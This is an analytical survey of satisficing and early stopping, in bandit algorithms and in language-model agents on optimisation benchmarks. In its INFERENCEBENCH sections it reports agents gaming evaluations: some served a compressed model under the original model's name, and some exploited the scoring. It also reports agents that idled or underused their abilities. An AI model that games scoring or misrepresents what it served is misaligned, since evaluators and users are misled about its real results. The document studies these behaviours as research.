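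This result appears to conflict with the claim by Reverdy and colleagues that satisficing regret must grow logarithmically when δ is zero. They derived that claim by treating the task as equivalent to picking all the satisfactory arms at once. But an agent that has found one satisfactory arm can keep choosing it without knowing which others are satisfactory, so its task is easier than the one in their proof.

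*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) describes an agent that accepts an arm more cautiously. In each round, the agent runs an ordinary bandit algorithm to find a candidate arm, samples that arm a set number of times, and then keeps it for as long as a pessimistic estimate of its reward passes a test. If the test fails, a new round begins. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) applies a similar procedure to problems in which each choice also uses up limited resources.

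A high average reward may not be enough if every reward has to meet a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and rewards follow a bell curve. An arm with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 meets the threshold about 75% of the time. An arm with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 meets it about 84% of the time. Reverdy and colleagues call choosing by this probability *robust satisficing*. It can favour the arm with the lower average, as it does here, which makes sense for an agent that gets only one attempt.

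### When the level is too low or too high

A designer who doesn't know the rewards can only place the level between the two best arms by luck. If the level is lower, several arms are satisfactory, and RS tends to stay with the one it has tried most. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give an example with a level of 0.3, where one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another has averaged 0.6 over two. RS multiplies each arm's number of trials by the amount its average exceeds the level, which gives 0.7 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second, so it picks the arm with the lower average.

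The agent will probably never switch. If the observed averages are accurate, each further trial raises the chosen arm's value by 0.1 on average, while the other arm's value doesn't change. The agent loses 0.2 per trial compared with the better arm, but has no satisficing regret. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that RS eventually chooses only satisfactory arms if any exist, but it may not find the best one. They defend its preference for familiar arms by arguing that a longer record is less likely to be a fluke.

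If the level is above every arm's average, RS never settles on one arm. In the example with arms A and B, suppose the observed averages of 0.5 and 0.4 are also the true ones, and the level stays at 0.6. A falls short by 0.1 and B by 0.2, and the agent balances the two by trying A twice as often, so B gets a third of all trials forever. Raising a level that is already out of reach makes the agent less selective. At a level of 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.6, and B's share rises to about 45%.

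Shinriki and colleagues tested two levels on eight arms with random payout probabilities, averaging over 1,000 simulations. With the level halfway between the two best arms, RS had lower ordinary regret than SAT-UCB+, a SAT-UCB variant that Michel and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee yet. With the level at 1.0, standard RS's regret grew in proportion to the number of trials. They didn't simulate a level that several arms could meet, the case where satisficing and maximising differ most.

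They also tested a version of RS that lowers a level it can't reach. It compares every other arm with the one with the highest average so far, and lowers the level once there is enough evidence that the others are no better. In the example with A and B, the rule leaves the level at 0.6 after 100 trials. If the averages are unchanged after 400 trials of A and 100 of B, it lowers the level to about 0.515. The agent then chooses A, whereas at 0.6 it would still choose B.

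This version had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ when it started with a level of 1.0. It works much like Simon's falling aspiration level, except that the strength of the evidence determines how far the level falls. Shinriki and colleagues have not proved that the rule is optimal, and they tested it only on rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities.

### When time is short

An agent may have good reason to satisfice even if it could eventually find the best arm. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the first 10 trials carry about 10% of the total weight and the first 500 carry more than 99%. An agent that needs 500 trials to identify the best arm would then gain almost nothing from knowing it.

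*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) presents a satisficing variant of Thompson sampling. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the agent draws a plausible average reward for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. This can work badly with a huge number of arms, because some untried arm will almost always have the highest draw, so the agent keeps trying new arms and makes little use of the good ones it has already found.

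Satisficing Thompson sampling looks for an arm that is close to the best but takes less information to find. If average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts anything within 0.1 of the top, one arm in ten is good enough. The agent then needs to try only about ten arms on average, however many there are, although it needs repeated trials to judge each one. Russo and Van Roy show that the advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large. An earlier version of the work, *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), explains that the gain is large when the best action is much harder to identify than good alternatives.

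Here an arm is good enough if its reward is within a certain distance of the best arm's, whereas SAT-UCB and RS use a fixed reward level. Some arm always meets this relative standard, even when no arm can reach a fixed level. But the agent has to form beliefs about how good the best arm is, and a wrong belief could make it stop too early or search too long.

### Larger problems

In most reinforcement learning tasks, each action also changes the situation the agent faces next. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) extends Russo and Van Roy's approach to such tasks, using neural networks to estimate the long-run value of each action. In their example, an agent shopping online would have to go through hundreds or thousands of offers to be sure of finding the best one.

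The original agent draws one plausible set of action values and takes the best action under that draw. The satisficing agent built from it uses many draws to compute a probability for each action. It looks for probabilities that require as little information as possible about the true values while keeping the expected loss small. The loss is the squared difference in value between the best action and the chosen one, so an action that is 0.1 worse than the best loses only 0.01, while one that is 0.5 worse loses 0.25. The agent therefore gains little by learning which of two nearly equal actions is better.

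A setting called β determines how heavily the agent weighs this loss. When β is zero, the agent acts at random. As β rises, it puts more effort into finding the best action. Arumugam and colleagues tested the agent in small grid worlds, where it started in a corner, saw only part of the grid and had to reach a goal square. The quality of the learned policies varied widely with β. The agent could also learn optimal behaviour more efficiently than the agent it was based on, so a preference for easily learned actions doesn't always worsen the result.

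β is not an aspiration level in the ordinary sense. A designer can't use it to request a particular score, and has to tune it for each problem. The satisficing agent also needs more computation at every step, so its savings are in exploration and not necessarily in total computing effort.

*Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021) extended RS to problems where the best choice depends on the circumstances, such as which advert to show to which user. Its agent explored less and ran faster than existing algorithms. But the agent used the same aspiration level throughout, and a click rate that is easy to reach with one user may be impossible with another. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* studies satisficing more generally in tasks with changing situations. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner note there that many tasks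 have plenty of good solutions and no single best one that stands out.

### Agents that take a requested score

A *return-conditioned policy* takes the desired score as an input. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a neural network on records of past play to predict the next action from the situation and the points still to come in that record. The user enters a target score when running the agent. If the target is 90 and the agent earns 20 points, the network receives 70 as the remaining target.

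Chen, Lu and colleagues varied the target in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Higher targets generally led to higher scores. The scores matched the targets almost exactly in some tasks, including the game Pong, and less closely in others.

A return-conditioned policy differs from a satisficer because it treats its target as a score to match, not a minimum. A satisficer that needs 50 points accepts 90, while a return-conditioned policy given a target of 50 imitates play that earned 50. Once it has earned 50 points, its remaining target is zero, and it imitates play that earned no further points. It may therefore appear to stop seeking points because it has enough, although it never judged whether its result was good enough.

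The method can also fail when scores depend on luck. Suppose a safe move always earns 6 points, while a gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record that earned 10 used the gamble, so a policy with a target of 10 will gamble and earn 1 point on average, while a policy with a target of 6 will play safe and earn 6.

### Choosing the level

With all of these methods, the designer must choose the level that counts as good enough. Reverdy and colleagues compare this to Wald's test, where someone must first choose the acceptable error rates. Shinriki and colleagues suggest tying the level to something the agent needs, such as its energy budget. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi propose running several agents in parallel with different levels. If one agent succeeds at 0.6 and another fails at 0.7, the best attainable result probably lies between those levels, and further runs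 can narrow the range.

Because designers supply the threshold, there is also a limit to what we can learn about other agents from these experiments. RS settles on a satisfactory arm because its formula compares every arm with an aspiration level. Its behaviour shows how satisficing affects exploration and reward, but not whether an agent trained to maximise reward would learn to satisfice. A language-model agent usually has no aspiration level that researchers can read off or adjust, so they must infer any standard it has from when it stops.

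## How can satisficing be measured?

Researchers can easily record when a language-model agent stops, but they can't determine why from the time alone. To find out, they have to record more about each run and compare it with runs that had a different criterion.

### What each measure captures

In an invented run of the earlier task, an agent has three hours to cut a program's running time from 60 seconds to below 10. It reaches 9.5 seconds after 20 minutes and 8 seconds after 50. It then tries three more changes, none of which helps, and declares the task complete after 80 minutes. An expert with the same three hours got the program down to 2 seconds.

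The agent's 60-minute termination lag makes it look like a maximiser, but it also left 100 minutes of its budget and 6 seconds of headroom unused, as a satisficer would. The time of its last improvement suggests that it ran out of ideas, because none of the changes it tried in its last 30 minutes worked.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, tokens or tool calls | How active the agent was | Whether the activity was useful |
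| Distinct experiments tried | How widely the agent searched | How promising each experiment was |
| Budget left at the completion declaration | Whether the agent could have continued | Whether it had met the criterion |
| Time of the last improvement | How long it worked without progress | Whether it was still trying to improve the result or only checking it |
| Termination lag | How much work followed the first correct result | Whether the agent knew the result was correct |
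| Headroom | How much better the result could have been | Whether this agent could have done better |

Some of these measures need more than a log of the run. To count distinct experiments, someone has to decide what makes two experiments different. For example, an agent that raises one setting from 4 to 8 and then to 16 has run two experiments but tried only one idea. Measuring termination lag requires testing every version of the work, not just the last. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after each step and tested the versions after the run, so the agents never saw the results.

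Headroom depends on what the agent is compared with. An expert may know the program well or have had more time than the agent. An automatic search tries many variants and keeps the best. It can run on exactly the agent's budget, but it covers only the kinds of variant its designers thought of. Headroom can also grow after the run ends if somebody finds a better solution.

### Why effort counts mislead

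*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks written by experienced engineers, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 67.3%, and took a median of 160 steps. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps, a median of 33, and scored 63.7%. The difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps, a median of 166, and came fourth.

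Measuring effort in minutes rather than steps changes the order of the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the second-shortest median run, at 40 minutes including grading, while Qwen 3.8 Max took fewer steps but 100 minutes. A step is one turn by the model, and models may do very different amounts of work in a turn. The models also had different tools. Gemini had separate commands for reading, searching and editing files, while GPT-6 Astra did everything through a shell, where one command can combine several operations. That may explain part of the gap, but Claude Opus 5.5 also had a shell.

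Within each model, the correlation between the number of steps in a run and the run's score was between −0.15 and +0.17, so the number of steps accounts for at most 3% of the variation in scores. Extra work may still help, because harder tasks probably take more steps and earn lower scores, which could hide a benefit from working longer on any one task.

Unused budget is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that appears to stop once its work is good enough may have fallen short of the criterion. GPT-6 Astra's median run used about 3% of the 1,000 steps allowed, but only 23.4% of its runs earned full marks. The agent had no way of knowing that the rest fell short, because its instructions specified only that hidden tests would grade the work.

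Success rates have a different fault, since they treat all successful runs alike. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese. The agent talks to a simulated passenger and uses tools to look up places and book rides. People did the same tasks first, and the study used their median numbers of tool calls and messages as a reference. Of 496 successful runs by models, only 10.3% stayed within both medians.

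Han and colleagues then asked people which of two successful runs was more efficient, and used the answers to set a penalty for excess effort. A successful run starts with a score of 1, which they multiply by about 0.88 for each excess tool call and 0.78 for each excess message. One agent booked a ride to a McDonald's with 18 excess tool calls, five of them searches for wrong guesses at the location before it used the destination it already had. Its run scores 0.11. Another agent asked for the same address three times after the passenger had told it to handle the booking, and its run scores 0.16. Both runs count as 1 in a success rate. The model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on the efficiency score.

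However, the formula predicted people's preferences no better than chance when runs differed only in tool calls. Two people who judged such pairs agreed 78% of the time, so they were responding to something the counts don't capture. An extra search may be redundant, or it may confirm that a pickup point will work. Likewise, an agent that makes 20 tool calls after meeting its criterion might be looking for a better result or checking the one it has. Distinguishing between these requires examining what the calls did.

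### Stopping sooner or progressing faster

A change that shortens runs may make an agent stop sooner, progress faster, or both. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these effects in language models that reason at length before answering a multiple-choice question. They used two gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high effort settings. They cut off a high-effort run after the number of tokens that a low- or medium-effort run had used to finish the same question, then recorded the answer the high-effort run favoured at that point.

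The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. Carlon and colleagues also compared all runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which run had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, while pairs in which both were still running added −1.0 to +3.2. Most of the early advantage therefore came from finishing sooner rather than from making better use of each token, and high effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish.

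Instructions can also affect progress. When Carlon and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-14B, to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5% on one benchmark. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher even where both runs were unfinished. Telling the model how many tokens it had shortened its reasoning by 12–17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same length.

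Comparisons among unfinished runs need care, because the runs that remain become less typical over time. On a set of graduate-level science questions, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs were still going after 8,192 tokens. Those runs were probably on the harder questions, so their accuracy is weak evidence of the model's overall accuracy.

The same problem arises with targets. An agent with an easy target may choose quick fixes from the start, while one with a difficult target may begin by rewriting the slow part of the program. Their scores will then differ before either has met its target, so the gap between their final results will reflect how they worked as well as when they stopped. Plotting each run's best score against time would reveal this early difference.

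### Comparing a model with its own ability

Headroom against an expert doesn't show whether the agent could have done better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by comparing a model's performance with what its own measured abilities would allow. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

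goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average performance, "random" is the performance of random choices, and "full ability" is an estimate of how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings were typically off by about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first gave the model the simpler task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimates. They used the simulated tower heights to estimate how tall a tower the model could build if it used its full ability.

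With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower 15 cm high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm given its measuring errors, but actually averages 16.2 cm. It beats a random pair by 1.2 cm when it could have done so by 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.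 Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what it could have built.

Longer conversations could have caused the drop, since models often do worse with more text. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some of the long conversations. Length therefore didn't fully explain the drop.

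A low score shows that a model left some of its ability unused, but not that it satisficed. The model may have accepted a tower that was probably tall enough, or it may have trusted a single reading too much. The measure also misses low effort that extends to the simple task. A model that never takes more than three readings can score 1 without trying hard, because its full-ability figure is also based on three readings. The models are old, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

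### Assigning the target at random

The clearest test for satisficing is to change the target and keep everything else the same. A researcher could have one agent speed up the same program in many runs, with the same budget and harness each time, and randomly assign each run one of three instructions. The first is only to make the program faster, the second is to make it at least twice as fast, and the third is to make it at least 4.5 times as fast. The harness shows the agent its current speedup after every change. The table gives invented median speedups and what each set would suggest.

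| No target | Target of 2 | Target of 4.5 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | The target affects where the agent stops |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | The target has no visible effect |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | A difficult target raises effort, but an easy one doesn't lower it |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | The agent stops at an easy target, but can't or won't exceed 3.0 |

In the first row, 2.2 is the best evidence of satisficing. The same agent usually reaches 3.0 without a target, so it is unlikely to have run out of ideas at 2.2. It also reached 4.6, so 3.0 wasn't its limit either. An agent that gets 3.0 in all three groups may have a private standard, a fixed working time or no further ideas, but the stated target isn't what stops it.

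To test whether a target makes an agent ease off, the researcher should first run a group without a target, then set the low target below the level where those runs usually end. If they usually end at 3.0, a "low" target of 3.5 is too high for this test. The researcher should also look at the full spread of results, because very different runs can share one median. For instance, if just over half the runs stop at 2.2 and the rest continue to 5, the median is still 2.2.

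A target may also change what the agent thinks is possible, as Hume's hint to Claude did. An agent asked for a speedup of 2 might infer that 2 is about the best anyone expects, and stop because it sees little chance of more. Telling all three groups that an expert reached a speedup of 6 would largely rule out this explanation.

Random assignment helps rule out other explanations for early stopping. Every group has the same task and the same agent, so a difference in when groups stop can't be due to an easier task or a weaker agent that runs out of ideas sooner. The record of the run also fills up the model's context (the text it can take into account), but this affects the groups about equally until the first group begins to stop. Comparing different tasks or different models doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

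Showing the agent its score rules out another explanation for why it stopped, which is that it wrongly thought it had met the target. The score should be as exact as possible, because if it varies between runs, the agent may exceed the target to be safe. For example, a count of simulated clock cycles is better than a measured running time. But an agent that stops at the target when it can see its score might behave differently when the tests are hidden, as they are in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Repeating the experiment with the score hidden would measure this difference.

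Results from one program can't support a general claim about an agent. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that rerunning their agents on the same tasks shifted overall scores by 0.4 to 1.9 points either way, while the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was 3.3 to 5.5 points. Adding tasks would probably reduce uncertainty more than rerunning the same ones.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, used similar reasoning but varied the budget and other instructions instead of the target. Their agents answered questions with a search tool that sometimes returned only useless results. When the prompt stated a budget of eight actions, small models mostly waited until the last action to answer. They succeeded at least as often as when the harness forced them to answer after five useless results in a row, so success rates couldn't distinguish the two policies. Doubling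 the budget revealed the difference. The models that knew their budget waited until the sixteenth action and made about twice as many tool calls for no gain, while those under the forced rule answered at about the same point as before.

### Estimating the stopping hazard

The estimated stopping hazard is the number of runs that stopped divided by the number of steps at which a run could have stopped. If 20 runs each take 10 steps within some range of scores, and 4 of them stop there, the estimated hazard in that range is 4/200, or 2% per step.

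Satisficing can be measured by comparing an agent's stopping hazard before and after it meets the criterion, but the sample has to include runs that came close to the criterion and stopped without meeting it. If the sample contains only runs that met the criterion, the hazard before that point is zero by construction, because the sample leaves out every run that stopped earlier. The comparison then always shows a jump, even for an agent that stops at random.

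It is better to group steps by the best score the run has reached so far. These invented counts compare runs just below and just above a speedup of 2:

| Best speedup so far | Stops with a target of 2 | Stops with no target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.0 | 8 in 400 steps (2%) | 8 in 400 steps (2%) |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 60 in 300 steps (20%) | 9 in 300 steps (3%) |

The hazard rises by 18 percentage points in the group with the target, but by only 1 point in the group without it. With a hazard of 20% per step, 89% of runs would end within ten steps, compared with 26% at 3%. The researcher should follow runs for some time after they meet the target, because some agents may check their result before stopping.

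Agents may also become more likely to stop as a run gets longer, whatever their score. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated hazards in a way that allows for this. In their experiment, agents could take a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps, which ended the run, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. Their statistical model gives each step its own baseline hazard and then estimates how much other factors raise or lower it. Adapted to targets, it becomes

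log(h / (1 − h)) = α + βM

where h is the hazard, α is the baseline for that step, and M is 0 until the run reaches a speedup of 2 and 1 afterwards. If the baseline were the same at every step, the invented counts would give a β of about 2.5 with the target, which means that reaching 2 multiplies the odds of stopping by about 12. Without the target, β would be about 0.4.

The first measure used by Zhang and colleagues shows why the baseline matters. It compared how often agents answered after four or five failed searches with how often they answered after one or two. A simulated agent that stopped based only on elapsed time scored high, because more failed searches took more time. They therefore compared agents that had seen different evidence by the same step. The equivalent test for satisficing compares runs that have met their target with runs that haven't, at the same step.

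Runs that hit the budget add to the count of steps but not to the count of stops. If five of ten runs stop at step 40 and the other five reach a limit of 100 steps, the correct hazard is 5 stops in 700 steps, or 0.7% per step. Leaving out the five long runs raises the estimate to 2.5%, and counting them as voluntary stops doubles it to 1.4%. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran runs that hit a step or token limit, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Their step counts may therefore understate how long these two models tend to work.

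*DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents deploy research software, records how each run ended. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 45 of its 51 runs itself, and 42 of those had failed, so it mostly stopped too early. GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time in 16 of its 51 runs, but 7 of those 16 passed the verifier. In those 7 runs, the agent had produced a working result but hadn't stopped, whereas a satisficer that recognised its success would have stopped.

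## Do language-model agents stop early on open-ended tasks?

Many open-ended tasks have no score that marks them as finished. A user may ask an agent to make a program faster or a language model smaller, and almost any result could be improved. An agent that satisfices on such a task must be using its own standard, since nobody has given it one. Agents often submit results well short of the best known ones, and they often stop looking for improvements long before they have to. The reason is harder to establish, and the instructions in one large study practically encouraged agents to stop.

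### When any speedup counts as success

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. In each task, the agent receives a library's source code and a short, slow script. It must make the script faster by editing the library, without breaking any tests that the library already passes. For every task, the library's maintainers had already accepted a human expert's solution, but the agent doesn't see that solution or know how much faster it made the script.

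The score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made a script 5 times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the agent scores 0.24. A change that breaks a test counts as no speedup. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.225, and GPT-5 came second with 0.157.

These averages make the agents look further behind than they were on a typical task, so they don't show how much of the available speedup an agent usually reached. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks but averaged 0.148, because the average is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum score of 0.001 on the last one would average 0.33. Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 0.225, beat the expert on 43% of tasks, broke tests on 9% and slowed the script down on 1%. On the remaining 47%, it made the script faster, but by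 less than the expert did. Any tendency to stop too early should show up in this last group.

Each run could take up to 100 actions and three hours. The runs that beat the expert were the shortest. Runs that fell short had a median length of 30 to 50 actions, so a typical one left at least half of its actions unused. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing. In their account, the agent accepts the first measurable speedup and stops, whereas an expert would look for a deeper one.

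However, the user asked for little more than that. The instructions were to make the script faster, to consider other approaches if performance had not improved, and to finish "once you are satisfied". Any speedup meets these instructions if they are taken literally, so an agent that stops at 1.2 has done what the user asked, and nothing in the prompt suggests that 5 is possible. Early stopping on these tasks may therefore be satisficing against a very low stated standard, and the same agent might continue if the user asked for the largest speedup it could find.

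### Stopping too soon or looking in the wrong place

Another of Ma and colleagues' findings suggests a different explanation, which is that the agents often worked on the wrong code. The researchers used a profiler, which records how long a program spends in each of its functions, to find where the experts had saved time. They did this for five agent set-ups with older models, and counted only changes that passed the tests and made the script faster. Over 68% of the experts' savings came from functions that the agents never edited. The agents missed 37–48% of the savings by working in the wrong files, and another 27–33% by working on the wrong functions in the right files.

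An agent that edits the wrong function may have stopped because it accepted a small speedup without checking what was using the rest of the runtime. Or it may have checked, found nothing it knew how to improve, and given up. Asking for a larger speedup would help in the first case, but in the second, it needs better ideas about where to look.

Individual tasks illustrate both problems. On one pandas task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a different file from the expert and missed most of the available speedup. On another, it edited the same function as the expert but made a shallower change. The expert avoided converting the data to a slow format, which made the script 20.5 times faster. The agent added a shortcut for data with no missing values, which made the script 2.3 times faster. The second task fits the satisficing account better, because the agent found the right function but missed most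 of the speedup, though it may not have known how to do what the expert did.

Counting the actions between each run's last improvement and its end would help test whether agents stop at the first measurable speedup. The total number of actions isn't enough, because a run of 40 actions might be a long search that ended at the first speedup, which fits this account, or an early speedup followed by a long, fruitless search for another, which doesn't. Ma and colleagues have released the records needed for this count.

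The short runs that beat the expert don't show satisficing either. The agent didn't know the expert's speedup, so matching it can't have been the agent's reason for stopping. Agents did best on scripts that were quick to run and had only a small speedup available, and these scripts probably also took fewer actions. The length of the expert's edit made little difference to the agents' scores, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was deciding where to edit.

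The finding about missed functions also has limits. Agents can succeed without following the expert's approach. On one task, GPT-5 mini used a different technique to make a script 1.98 times faster, while the expert's technique made it only 1.38 times faster. The finding also comes from older models and may not hold for a model such as GPT-5.2, which beat the expert on more than half of the tasks. For the profiled models, though, looking in the wrong part of the code explains much of the shortfall without assuming anything about what the agents regarded as good enough.

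### An agent that can't end its run

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave its agents a much stronger instruction, to "continuously drive up the evaluation scores until the clock runs out". Each agent had two hours and one powerful graphics processor to set up a server that runs a given language model and answers requests as fast as possible. The harness resumed any agent that exited early, so agents could not end their runs early, but they could stop searching for a better result and spend the remaining time on something else.

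The task had four versions. One measured the wait for the first word of an answer, one the speed of writing long answers, one the number of requests served when many arrive at once, and one a mixture of all three. The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings, running each combination three times on each version, for a total of 180 runs. They scored each server by its speedup over a simple baseline server, and gave a score of 1 to any run whose final server was broken, inaccurate or against the rules.

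They also ran automatic searches, which use no knowledge of language models, for two hours each. Each search starts the server with one combination of settings, measures its speed, tries another and keeps the best. Random search picks the combinations blindly, while a method called SMAC uses earlier results to choose the next one. The table compares them with the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with the default settings of vLLM, a popular program for running such servers.

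| Task version | vLLM defaults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Random search | SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 1.25 | 3.47 | 4.21 | 4.37 |
| Long answers | 2.25 | 12.03 | 11.34 | 15.23 |
| Many requests | 48.69 | 33.93 | 41.81 | 46.70 |
| Mixture | 1.96 | 3.01 | 5.42 | 5.69 |
| Overall | 4.05 | 8.08 | 10.20 | 11.53 |

With only three runs per task version, the overall gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and random search could be due to chance, but the gap to SMAC is harder to attribute to chance. Most other agents did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight of the 15 scored below a vLLM server with default settings.

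The agents experimented very little. Of the 180 runs, 169 ended with a vLLM server. Agents tried one distinct set of non-default settings in the median run, none in 31% of runs, and more than one in only 8%. When they restarted their server, they reused the same settings 81% of the time, which suggests they were usually recovering from a crash rather than testing an idea.

The agents knew what an engineer would try, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain this. In 96% of runs, the agent mentioned quantization, which speeds a model up by storing its numbers less precisely, and in 84% it mentioned speculation, in which the server guesses several words ahead and then checks them. But the agents rarely used what they knew to run a series of experiments.

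An agent can stop searching before its run ends, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in one run. It had a working server after 28 minutes, tried two small changes, and ran out of memory on a restart. For roughly the last 90 minutes, it made no new experiments and repeatedly checked that the server was ready and restated its plan. It said that the server was valid and that "further changes risk breaking the deployment".

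Measured by effort, this agent would probably count as busy until the end. It gave risk, rather than satisfaction with the speed, as its reason for not experimenting. The risk was real, since 63 of the 180 runs failed to produce a valid result. But the agent could have saved its working launch script, tried something bolder and restored the old script if the experiment failed. The researchers found no case among the 63 failed runs where the agent clearly went back to an earlier, simpler version after an unsuccessful experiment. Agents that don't go back to a saved version have good reason to fear every change, so their caution may come from poor working habits.

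Those habits also explain part of the gap between the agents and automatic search. Some agents measured a fast server during the run and then replaced or broke it. If each run counted its best valid server instead of its last one, Claude Opus 4.6 would rise from 3.89 to 7.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 8.08 to 9.44. Even then, no single agent would match either search overall. The room for improvement in the final result therefore overstates how early some agents stopped searching, because they had already found a faster server and lost it.

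The comparison with automatic search is also somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers chose vLLM for the searches in the table and listed the settings to vary, while each agent had to make these choices itself and get a server running within its two hours. But vLLM's documentation describes the same settings, and the agents were free to write any program, including a random search.

The version with many requests shows that extra effort can even be harmful, since the untouched vLLM server beat every agent's average. Failed runs don't explain this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced a valid server in all 12 of its runs. SMAC also scored slightly below the defaults when it was limited to vLLM, but a search on a different serving program reached 89. Agents could have scored much higher, but only by reconsidering their first choice of program, which almost none did.

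### Clearer instructions and longer budgets

If agents search too little because they organise their work badly, a better procedure should help. *INFERENCEBENCH* tested this by giving GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 a new prompt with instructions to measure a baseline first, change one thing per experiment, record each result before going on, and keep the last 15 minutes for checking the final server. The prompt contained no suggested settings.

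The effect differed greatly between the two models. GPT-5.4 rose only from 5.08 to 5.51. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 2.25 to 8.61, higher than any agent scored with the original prompt, and its valid runs increased from 5 to 11 out of 12. On the first-word version it scored 4.58, slightly above SMAC's 4.37. Much of Claude Opus 4.7's original shortfall was therefore not due to a lack of ability, and a model with a fixed private standard of about 2 would be unlikely to continue to 8.61. Both models still scored below SMAC overall, especially on the two versions where several settings interact.

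The researchers also made the opposite change, removing the prompt's list of possible optimisations. GPT-5.4's score fell from 5.08 to 2.62. It made only minor adjustments to vLLM, and in most runs it never tried to quantize the model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same, but a judge flagged six of its 12 runs for breaking the rules, for example by serving a ready-made compressed model under the original model's name. For GPT-5.4 at least, the search seems to have depended on how many options the prompt named. This fits an agent that stops when it runs out of ideas to try better than one that stops when its server reaches an internal speed threshold, since that threshold wouldn't depend on the list.

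Increasing the time budget beyond two hours helped little. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.42 with one hour, 3.37 with two, 3.31 with four and 3.24 with eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern with lower scores, including 2.96 at two hours and 2.81 at eight. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, rose slightly from 1.05 at one hour to 1.35 at eight.

An agent with a graded payoff and useful ideas left should do better with more time. The flat scores are consistent with satisficing, but also with agents running out of ideas. Part of the decline after two hours came from agents that used the extra time to break a working server or exploit the scoring, and such runs count as 1. A flat average can therefore include both agents that had stopped searching and agents that were still making changes, whether those changes helped or hurt.

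### After a large gain or several failures

Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025), in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, studied a smaller task in which the stopping point is easier to interpret. A language model tries to speed up a program's loops by suggesting changes, such as splitting the work across several processor cores. After each suggestion, a compiler checks that the change preserves the program's results, runs the new version and reports how much faster or slower it is. The model then suggests another change. The researchers instructed the model to issue a stop command once it believed that no promising changes remained.

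The models often stopped too soon. Some stopped after a large jump in speed, which looks like satisficing, and others stopped after several failed attempts, which looks more like giving up.
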